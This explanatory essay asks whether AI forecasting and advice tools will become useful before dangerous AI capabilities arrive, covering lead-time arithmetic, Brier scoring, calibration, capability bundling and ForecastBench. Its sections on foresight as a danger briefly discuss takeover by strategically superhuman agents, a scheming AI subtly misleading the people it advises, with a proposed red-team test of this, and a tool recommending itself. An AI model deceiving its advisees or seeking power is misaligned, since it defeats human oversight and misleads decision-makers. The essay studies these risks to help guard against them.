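# Whether AI forecasting and advice will become good enough before dangerous AI capabilities arrive

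## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting uses AI systems, mostly language models (programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions in ordinary words), to estimate how likely future events are. AI advice also recommends what to do. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that such systems will help governments and companies foresee and avoid disasters, including any that AI might cause.

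AI forecasting help may come too late, because the same progress that improves a forecaster may also produce systems able to break into power grids or help someone make a biological weapon. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that people who simply wait for good decision tools may get them only after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. By then it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful, arguing that even slightly speeding up a protective capability could bring it in before the danger it is meant to counter.

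### Three kinds of capability

Forecasting skill is the ability to give accurate probabilities for future events. Advisory skill is the ability to say which of several actions would lead to better results, and why. Dangerous general capabilities are those that let an AI system, or a person using it, do large-scale harm. Examples include advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, and autonomous action that people cannot stop.

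If two countries are massing troops along a shared border, a system with forecasting skill might put the chance of war within a year at 12%, perhaps because about one in eight such stand-offs in the past ended in fighting. A foreign minister can't do much with that number alone, and also needs to know whether sanctions, an offer of talks or a peacekeeping force would lower it. To answer that, a system has to understand causes, including what each government fears and how it would interpret each move. A system with dangerous capabilities might cause the war without stating a probability or recommending a policy, by working unsupervised for weeks to forge orders, break into a command network and move money.

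The three overlap, since planning a long operation requires some sense of what will follow from each step. People disagree about how closely they are connected.

Of these, forecasting skill is the easiest to check. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) distinguishes tools that estimate what will probably happen from tools that explore what would follow from different actions, and predicts slower and noisier feedback for the second kind. For example, a minister who chooses talks over sanctions never learns what sanctions would have done. Ordinary scoring rules therefore measure forecasting skill, and a good score is at best indirect evidence of good advice.

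### Lead time

Lead time is the time between useful forecasting or advice and a given dangerous capability, less the time it takes people to start using the new tool:

L = D − S − U

D is the date the dangerous capability arrives, and S is the date the useful skill arrives. U is the uptake time, the delay between when a tool becomes good enough and when decision-makers act on its output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful forecasts arrive in month 12, ministries take 18 months to begin acting on them, and a dangerous hacking capability arrives in month 36. Then L = 36 − 12 − 18 = 6, so forecasts can shape decisions for six months before the capability arrives. If the capability arrives in month 24 instead, L = −6. The forecasts still arrive a year before the capability, but ministries only begin acting on them six months after it arrives.

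U can be long. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the Covid-19 vaccines built on it didn't arrive until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Some of that time was spent on development rather than adoption, so the example is only a rough guide to U.

The answer also depends on the thresholds for "useful" and "dangerous". The table applies different definitions to the same imaginary history, with U held at 12 months.

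| | Dangerous: helps a skilled hacker break into a company (month 20) | Dangerous: acts for weeks and nobody can stop it (month 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful: as accurate as an ordinary analyst (month 6) | L = +2 | L = +30 |
| Useful: as accurate as the best human forecasters (month 24) | L = −16 | L = +12 |

Someone who says that good forecasting will come first, but doesn't name thresholds, could be describing any of these four cells. Real dated thresholds raise the same difficulty. S should also refer to the right questions. A system might forecast elections well and new technology badly, and Forethought observes that past frequencies help least with some of the questions that matter most. A positive L is not always enough either, because two months of warning won't help much if the remedy takes a year to build.

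### Superforecasters

The usual human yardstick for S comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), which studied over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, reports that the project won by a wide margin every year. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. The first group had 60 members. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have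 slipped back toward the average in the second year, but *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of that. About 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Diligence contributed to their success, as superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, while other participants made fewer than two.

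"Superforecaster" is a rank within a pool of volunteers, which doesn't guarantee that its holder beats specialists. A popular claim is that superforecasters are 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) acknowledges in a correction that the study behind this claim had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The winning method in that study combined forecasts from a much wider group and adjusted them statistically.

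### The Brier score

The tournaments ranked people by the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

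The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f. The expected score works out as

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, so the best choice is f = p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects 0.21. Inflating the answer to 90% raises that to 0.25.

This holds for the expected score, but a contestant who cares only about finishing first has different incentives. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 answering a batch of questions about American politics in 2025, when the 2024 presidential election is a coin-flip. If that person answers every question as though one candidate is certain to win, they have an even chance of an excellent score and a better chance of finishing first than an honest forecaster.

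Papers use different scales, so readers should check the scale before comparing scores across them. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice what the formula above gives for a yes-or-no question. The 2019 chapter by members of the project writes out this two-part sum for a 60% forecast but mistakenly gives the one-part answer, 0.16, instead of 0.32.

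A more serious weakness for this question is that scores barely separate good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. The second is wrong by a factor of five, but the expected gap between their scores is only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. It would take about 475 independent questions of this kind for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling skill from luck.

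### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use.

Calibration is desirable, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is badly calibrated, because it always rains after a 75% forecast and never after a 25% one, but still scores 0.0625, far better than the one who says 50%.

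The Brier score is the sum of two parts that explain this. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and how often the event happened when that forecast was given. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among cases that received the same forecast, and it is low when the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups with similar outcomes. In the rain example, the second forecaster's error comes entirely from poor sorting, and the third's entirely from miscalibration.

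Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor sorting. If it rained on 40% of the days that a forecaster marked 70%, one can relabel those days 40%, which removes the error without changing how the days are sorted. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this works without hindsight, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that received the same forecast. Software can do this automatically for an AI system. Improving the sorting requires better knowledge of the subject.

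### Why accuracy is relative

A Brier score means little on its own because it depends on how often the forecast events happen. If they happen 5% of the time, a person who knows only that rate and always answers 5% averages 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If they happen half the time, the same method averages 0.25. A very good forecaster who scored 0.12 on the second set of questions would look worse than someone who knew only the base rate on the first. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes the general point that even a perfect model can have different expected scores on different data.

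People who choose their own questions can also improve their scores by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out. That paper and the Good Judgment Project both corrected for this by comparing each score with the other scores on the same question. In the experiments in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

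Scores also depend on when a forecast is made. On the 0-to-2 scale, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, when the news had often made the answer nearly certain. A fair comparison therefore needs forecasts made on the same questions on the same day, though some benchmarks use adjusted scores to compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions.

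Parity with superforecasters means that a statistical test finds no significant difference between an AI's accuracy and theirs. This does not prove that the two are equally accurate, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference.

### From question to probability

A forecast starts with a question precise enough to score. "Will there be a war?" needs a deadline, a definition of war and a source that will determine the answer. In Forethought's sketch of an automated forecaster, the system drafts several precise versions of the user's question.

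A single prompt is enough to get a forecast from a model. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives the model an event's title, its closing time, an excerpt from the rules and the possible outcomes, and asks for a rationale of two or three sentences and a probability between 0 and 1 for each outcome. The model cannot search, so beyond the prompt it has only what it learned in training. A base model here means a general-purpose model without specialised forecasting software. That software, called a scaffold, makes the model search, splits up the work and combines several forecasts.

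*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes most scaffolds as having two stages. First the model searches the web and other sources for evidence, then one or more further model calls read everything and write the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the question independently, each using the results of one search to choose the next, and each estimates a probability. Single runs are unstable because a copy may miss a key article or rely on the wrong past frequency. A supervising model then reads the copies' reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them.

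The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% where the evidence warrants 85%. Alur and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on human ratings. Their correction, Platt scaling, uses a fitted curve to move forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. If the curve squared the odds, for example, a forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) would become odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

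Designs differ in how they handle evidence. Murphy's system keeps a running note with a current probability, the main evidence on each side and open questions. It revises the note over at most ten steps and by default averages five separate attempts. Chen and colleagues show the model one piece of evidence at a time and ask only how strongly it favours each outcome. A fixed formula, Bayes' rule, then combines those judgements with a starting probability, so a user can delete one article and see how much the forecast changes.

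## The arguments for and against advancing forecasting and advice first

The dates in the lead-time formula depend partly on what people choose to build. Differential acceleration means deliberately speeding up a protective technology relative to dangerous ones. For forecasting and advice, it would mean getting useful systems sooner than general AI progress would deliver them, while bringing forward the dangers they should warn about by less, if at all.

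### From nanotechnology to AI tools

The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom doubted that governments could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since someone would probably break a worldwide ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. He argued that people can instead influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. His term "differential technological development" means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, for example, it would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral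 drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom also wanted technologies that help against many threats at once. He included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, partly because it could advise on policy. He thought the order of development mattered because a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period before people have defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safer. But the system giving the advice would also be the dangerous one. Later writers have instead looked for AI that is good enough to advise people but can't yet overpower them.

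Lukas Finnveden, in the Forethought essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), wants AI to become good at understanding the world faster than it becomes good at building things such as robots and better AI. Epistemics here means how people find out what is true, and understanding the world includes forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two competing feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the other, people improve safety research, risk forecasts and their ability to hold back AI development by using AI systems that are still safe, and these improvements let them use stronger systems safely.

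Also in March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by Forethought. They focus on applications of AI rather than its underlying design, and they prioritize speeding up good applications over slowing down bad ones. By February 2026, Forethought had moved on to outlining products. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* covers five groups of tools, including aids that flag misleading sentences and systems that let rivals check each other's promises without exposing secrets. The sketch of tools for strategic awareness includes an automated forecaster and two other tools. One simulates a scenario hundreds of times to find the points where it could have gone differently, and the other uses public sources to suggest why a government or company acted as it did.

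### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt claim that good forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects would give governments and companies time to prepare. If two rivals both trusted a system with a strong record, they might also expect the same things. Finnveden thinks the benefit could be very large, because few powerful people want AI to take over, so most of the risk comes from avoidable mistakes. Finnveden's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about this danger. That estimate is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people who see the danger will act on it.

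The argument also requires that someone can make the tools arrive earlier. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to speed them up by decades, since companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible. The gain may be only a few weeks or months for the most profitable or fashionable applications, but it could be many months or even years for those that make little money or are hard to imagine in advance.

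Weeks could still matter, because during rapid progress a few months can separate systems of very different ability. A forecasting tool that runs on the newest models may be far better than one that runs on models six months older. A small speedup can also let a tool arrive before the danger it addresses. If a tool would arrive one month after a hacking capability it could have warned about, speeding it up by two months would make it arrive a month before. Those two months would matter much less if the tool were already due two years before the capability, or two years after it.

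Forethought's levers affect different terms of the lead-time formula. Data, scaffolds and computing power make S, the date of useful skill, earlier, while work on adoption shortens U, the uptake time. Moving S a month earlier has the same effect on lead time as shortening U by a month.

Data includes both training material and tests. Someone who wants AI to prevent bad decisions could collect records of past mistakes, and someone who wants to automate a kind of research could save the working notes that researchers usually throw away. A benchmark gives developers a target, and if a computer can score the answers, a system can also learn from it directly, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Forecasting suits this method. Finnveden imagines some AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others answering them, and others reading the paper to grade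 the answers.

Training data is less useful to an AI forecaster the further ahead it has to predict. For events in the next few days, Finnveden expects enough examples to train a system into habits that nobody could put into words. For events one to twelve months away, there are too few examples for this, but developers can still test which ways of reasoning work best and teach those. For events more than a year away, results come too late to learn from, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what worked at shorter range. Many of the questions that matter for AI risk are about events this far away. Developers could test methods for these questions by training a competent model only on text from before some date, perhaps 3 or even 30 years ago, and checking its forecasts against what happened next. They would have to plan for this before a large training run begins,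 so it's hard to arrange at short notice.

Scaffolds can raise performance quickly, but the next generation of models may make them obsolete. Forethought thinks they can still be worth building if the boost comes during a critical period or helps people collect good data sooner. As AI systems take over research, whoever allocates computing power will increasingly decide which applications advance. This is a reason to start persuading AI companies and governments early to spend computing power on forecasting and advice.

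To encourage adoption, Forethought suggests better interfaces, a trusted brand, privacy protections and institutions that have prepared in advance. The 2026 sketch adds that the main users will probably be organisations, and that even when a tool is good for the organisation as a whole, somebody inside has to risk their reputation and budget on it.

Advancing forecasting and advice requires less agreement than slowing AI down. One group can build an AI forecaster on its own, whereas a local effort to stop a profitable technology often fails because another investor steps in. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives this as a main reason for preferring to speed up helpful tools. The main paper suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus.

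### Capability bundling

Capability bundling is the claim that forecasting, advisory and dangerous skills improve together because they depend on the same general abilities. If this is true, nobody can make good AI forecasting arrive much sooner without making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner too. The table gives the case for this claim, with examples.

| Ability | In a forecaster or adviser | In a dangerous agent |
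|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds the one article that changes the estimate | Finds the one server that nobody has patched |
| Causal reasoning | Works out whether sanctions would make war less likely | Works out which step would disable a safeguard |
| Models of other people | Predicts how a cabinet will vote | Predicts which employee will give up a password |
| Long planning | Traces a policy and its rivals' responses over two years | Carries out a two-year scheme and changes course when blocked |

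A good strategic adviser needs most of the abilities that people tend to list when they describe dangerous AI. For example, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* summarises a model of Carlsmith's in which a threatening system needs high skill in areas such as political and military strategy, the ability to plan towards goals, and a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would lead to. A commenter on *AI for epistemics* makes a similar point about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning. Better metacognition would reduce careless AI output and help people make AI safe, but it would also make AI more capable. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests that strategic analysis may come as part of broader AI systems rather than as a separate product.

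Finnveden gives four reasons why understanding and building might call for different methods, even if they draw on some of the same abilities. Builders usually get quicker and clearer feedback, for example by checking whether a program runs. They can more often use precise mathematical models. Their problems divide more easily into specialised parts, whereas a political forecast may have to combine economics, history and gossip. They also have less need to correct for political bias. Finnveden admits exceptions to all four but thinks the reasons hold often enough that one could be advanced somewhat without the other.

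These differences make separation more plausible, but the feedback point also implies that the default order is bad, because developers make the fastest progress where they can check results quickly. A commenter on Ben's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expects AI to become superhuman in mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, while it lags in philosophy and long-range strategy. Carlsmith lists "uneven capability arrival" among his practical worries, meaning that AI may learn to automate AI research well before it can help much with safety.

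Forecasting is a partial exception, because forecasts can be scored once their questions resolve. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) treats it as an easy case for this reason, but warns that very long-range forecasts are harder. Advice is harder to score, so the argument for separation is weaker for advice than for forecasting.

The strength of the bundling argument also depends on the danger. Finding a software flaw requires little knowledge of politics, so the argument is little help in predicting whether that capability will come before or after good political forecasts. It applies much more to an agent that pursues a goal for months among people trying to stop it.

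### Foresight as a danger in itself

On a stronger view, strategic foresight is itself dangerous in the wrong system. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), the forum writer benwr argues that humanity would permanently lose control to "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Such agents could be dangerous despite other weaknesses, since an agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can pay a person who can. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and benwr's list of them begins with accurate prediction of the world, especially of people and groups. On this view, AI agents pose no existential risk before they reach human-level strategic skill, but probably do soon afterward. An AI adviser good enough to guide a president would then be close to the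 threshold it was meant to warn about.

Commenters objected that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money couldn't do much harm, and that people would by then have AI tools of their own, which would make them harder for an agent to beat. In reply, benwr counted resources as part of strategic capacity, so that the laptop agent doesn't qualify, and argued that AI agents could copy many of the tools that strengthen people. Counting resources answers the first objection but makes the claim apply to fewer systems. Foresight becomes dangerous when a system also has money, access and freedom to act, and a forecaster that only returns a probability has none of these.

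One argument against advancing forecasting first is that people could misuse it. Forethought warns that foresight tools could help people scheme at everyone else's expense, and that if accuracy keeps improving with more computing power, the rich could use better forecasts to become richer. One reader of a post by Lizka Vaintrob imagined an authoritarian government getting better strategic insight first and using it to hold power permanently. It wouldn't need to deceive the public, who might never learn that the technology existed. Vaintrob agreed that who gets access first matters. Another reply pointed out that checking whether a plan concentrates power is often easier than devising one, which helps defenders as long as they can see the plan.

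Bostrom conceded in a footnote that tools that raise intelligence would also help evil people, but judged them still well worth promoting. Forethought makes the same judgement about its own tools and says that they are most likely to do good if many people have them. Lead time doesn't measure how many people have the tools, which matters because a year in which only one government has good forecasts might be worse than no lead at all.

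An AI system might also use foresight against the people it advises. Finnveden therefore distinguishes between the knowledge that developers can draw out of a system and the knowledge that the system can use for its own goals. In a test Finnveden proposes, one team would make an AI's forecasts as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers would watch whether people who rely on the AI's advice notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, developers should assume that a scheming system could mislead them about long-range questions too.

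Carlsmith calls the hopeful case the "sweet spot", a stage at which AI can greatly improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He acknowledges that there may be no such stage, that AI may pass through it too quickly, or that people may fail to get useful work out of the systems during it. He also notes that different tasks may have different sweet spots. Forecasting could well have an earlier one than strategic advice, because forecasts can be useful long before a system rivals the best human strategists.

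### A small model

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Let g be general AI capability and F be forecasting quality, both measured in months of general progress. Then

F = g + s

where s is the advantage from specialised effort. If s = 6, a specialised forecaster today is as good as a base model will be in six months.

Suppose forecasts become useful when F reaches a level u, and AI becomes dangerous when g reaches a level d. If g rises by one each month, useful forecasts arrive at S = u − s and the danger arrives at D = d, so

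L = (d − u) + s − U

The term d − u is the gap that would exist without any specialised work, and specialisation adds s to it. On the strictest version of bundling, useful forecasts and danger need the same level of general capability, so d = u and the whole lead before uptake is s. If specialisation adds six months and uptake takes twelve, then L = −6 months.

People who are optimistic about timing often assume that d − u is large. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) observes that technology rarely makes large jumps, so systems short of artificial general intelligence should already be able to change a great deal. It contrasts two paths. On the first, AI starts by improving how people find information and make decisions. On the second, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and decision-makers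 face the result with today's tools. In the model, d − u is large on the first path and close to zero on the second.

Because s counts months of general progress, it amounts to less calendar time when progress speeds up. If AI advances r times as fast as before, the lead becomes (d − u + s)/r − U. With d = u and s = 6, useful forecasts come six months before the danger when r = 1, but only two months before it when r = 3. A ministry's procurement process takes just as long in both cases. This weakens Forethought's point about rapid progress, because although each month of lead matters more when AI is advancing quickly, the same specialised effort produces fewer months of lead.

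Faster progress might also raise s. Forethought expects that as AI takes over research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong forecasting tools quickly. Whether s keeps up with r then depends on how much computing power goes to forecasting rather than to making AI more capable in general.

Specialised effort that directly advances forecasting by s months can also advance general capability, g, by ks months, where k is the size of the spillover. Useful forecasts then arrive s + ks months sooner, and the danger arrives ks months sooner. With s = 6 and k = 0.5, useful forecasts come nine months earlier and the danger three months earlier. The lead grows by six months, but measuring only the improvement in forecasting would overstate that gain by half. People working on other defences also have three months less. If instead s = 1 and k = 5,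 useful forecasts come six months earlier and the danger five months earlier, so the lead grows by only one month and most of the effect is faster AI progress.

Treating capability as one number is crude. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepted this in his comments on Carlsmith's similar model but criticised other simplifications. He doubted that capability and safety were separate enough to treat as two lines, and asked whose capability and safety the lines represented, since survival depends on what every developer does. Carlsmith replied that he had named many of these complications in an earlier essay and had chosen to keep the model simple. Wentworth's question matters for lead time because D depends on the most advanced or least careful developer anywhere, while S differs from user to user. For example, staff at a leading AI company can consult models that a foreign ministry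 may not see for months.

### Commercial demand

A common objection is that companies will build good forecasters anyway. Forethought accepts much of this in its appendices. A charity that pays for work a company would have done may only displace the company's effort, and falling costs may later make the work trivial to repeat. Forethought responds that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose tools that markets neglect or show companies that a tool is worth building.

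Finnveden also cites the "bitter lesson", an observation from AI research that methods exploiting more computing power tend to beat those relying on built-in human knowledge. This favours finding ways to generate huge numbers of scored questions over hand-crafting forecasting procedures. Finnveden advises against work that AI companies already have strong reasons to do, such as improving AI agents in general. In *Project idea*, Benjamin Todd (2024) recommends building organisations around tools that improve as AI improves, so that faster AI progress also makes them more helpful.

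The objection is strongest against ordinary forecasting, which already has paying customers. Bridgewater built the forecaster described earlier, and Forethought itself now thinks there is probably an appetite for investing in forecasting. Commercial demand is weaker for questions that nobody trades on. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* describes the valuable questions about long-term technology as hard, and answering them as closer to a research project than to the few hours' work behind most public forecasts. If companies do build everything early, charities can add less, but forecasting and advice will still arrive before dangerous capabilities.

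### Effects on general AI progress

Building these tools might also bring forward the dangers they are meant to address. Forethought replies that some tools, such as negotiation software, have little to do with the core of AI progress. Such software might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but either effect is probably small. Where a tool does speed up AI in general, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it early against the preparation people lose when other AI capabilities also arrive sooner.

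That is a fair way to weigh the tradeoff, but it doesn't settle the question for forecasting. If capabilities are even partly bundled, forecasting is less peripheral than negotiation software, and k is not close to zero. The commenter on Ben's post suggests that AI may lag in long-range strategy because it needs far more examples than people do, and few examples of long-range strategy exist. If so, the solution is to make AI learn from less data, which would be a general advance and a prospect the commenter calls scary.

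Some projects carry much less of this risk. A collection of dated documents or a set of well-written questions about biosecurity mostly helps forecasting, whereas a new method for training agents to reason for longer would improve almost every AI capability.

### Short leads and partial help

Specialised work on AI forecasting and advice may seem pointless if it speeds up their development by only a few months and institutions take longer than that to respond. Forethought answers that a brief advantage can be decisive at a crucial moment, or can last because early gains help produce later ones. The first argument fails whenever institutions take longer to adopt the tools than the advantage lasts, so it matters more whether early gains persist.

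Institutions can start using forecasting tools before the tools are good, which can shorten the delay in adopting a good one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good forecaster arrives in month 24, a ministry needs 18 months to adopt it, and the danger arrives in month 36. Then L = −6. If the ministry has been trying out a mediocre tool since month 10, and has already settled its security rules and trained its staff, it might need only 4 months to adopt the good one, which would raise L to +8. That gain of 14 months is more than twice the gain from specialised effort that adds six months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building, testing and integrating such tools now, so that many people are using them by the time AI progress becomes very fast.

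People can also extend a short lead by slowing AI development during it. Carlsmith argues that if the world can manage only a limited pause, the sweet spot may be the best time for it, because AI can then use the extra months for safety work. He also acknowledges that people who race toward dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment give others reason to doubt that they will, and that practicing restraint earlier might make later restraint easier. He later wrote an essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

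Even partial help from AI forecasting may compound. An early forecaster starts building a track record, which takes time and which later users will want to see. The forecaster's developers can also improve the next model faster. Finnveden thinks good judgement may reinforce itself too, because people who reason badly can't tell which methods lead to the truth, while those who reason a little better can choose better methods. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that such feedback loops could push society towards much better or much worse understanding than before.

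A mediocre tool that arrives early could win so much trust that better ones can't displace it, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that if careful builders hold back, that advantage may go to careless ones. This argument favours an early start only if users can tell careful builders from careless ones, which is easier with forecasting tools than with advice tools.

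## Question benchmarks: ForecastBench and tests on past events

Anyone can check an AI forecaster's accuracy once its questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this publicly since 2024 with ForecastBench, the only leading benchmark that also scores superforecasters. If "useful" means as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary public questions, ForecastBench's results suggest that S, the date of useful forecasts, is about July 2026, when the Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched them.

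All the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) still cited the July 2026 report in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking with people at the Institute.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench contains only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorised the answer or find it by searching. Software adds questions every night and releases a new set every two weeks. Each set now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the two halves count equally toward the overall score.

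Dataset questions come from templates filled in with published statistics, such as conflict records, economic series, share prices and Wikipedia tables. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent 30-day average. Market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price roughly gives the event's probability. The others combine forecasts that people submit. Both the trading price and the combined forecast count as a "price" here.

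The organisers fix each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. On the day they fix the set, they also record the price of each market question. Forecasters receive this price with the question on the tournament leaderboard, where teams may use any software, but not on the baseline leaderboard, which tests models without search or other tools.

ForecastBench has so far provided little evidence about forecasts several years ahead, which many decisions about AI need, because it has to wait for real outcomes. Its dataset questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but the results in the first paper, by Karger and colleagues, stop at 180 days. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons.

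For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. Each superforecaster received 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200 and had nine days to work on them. About halfway through, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, and answer extra questions. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, and never fewer than three. The benchmark scores the median answer.

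### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

An AI system that enters ForecastBench in 2026 faces different questions from those superforecasters answered in 2024. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced the difficulty-adjusted Brier score to correct for this.

For a market question, the correction subtracts the market's squared error. Suppose the market probability of an event is 80% and the event happens. The market's error is then 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, while one who said 50% has an error of 0.25 and an adjusted score of +0.21. The leaderboard averages these differences and adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool, so the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

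Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. If the same AI model does worse on a new set than on an old one, the new questions were probably harder. This method needs forecasters whose question sets overlap. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the benchmark can compare it with the superforecasters only through other AI models that link the two sets.

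Rankings are also unstable until enough questions have resolved, so a system joins the tournament leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first forecast in the round of 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. A preliminary leaderboard lists a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has reported the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

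Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100

where B is the average Brier score. The superforecasters' score at the time was 0.086. Its square root is about 0.293, which gives an index of about 70.7 (the published figure is 70.6, presumably because of rounding). Higher is better, 100 is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gives 50.

The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of 51.

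Kučinskas and colleagues first said that the index rewards honest forecasts just as the Brier score does, and corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would maximise their expected index by saying 100%. With ten independent questions, the best answer is very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before it takes the square root.

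### From a clear human lead to parity

Superforecasters were well ahead in the first paper. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their lead over the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001), even though the model had the market prices. The best model without those prices scored 0.136. Giving models recent news articles didn't help.

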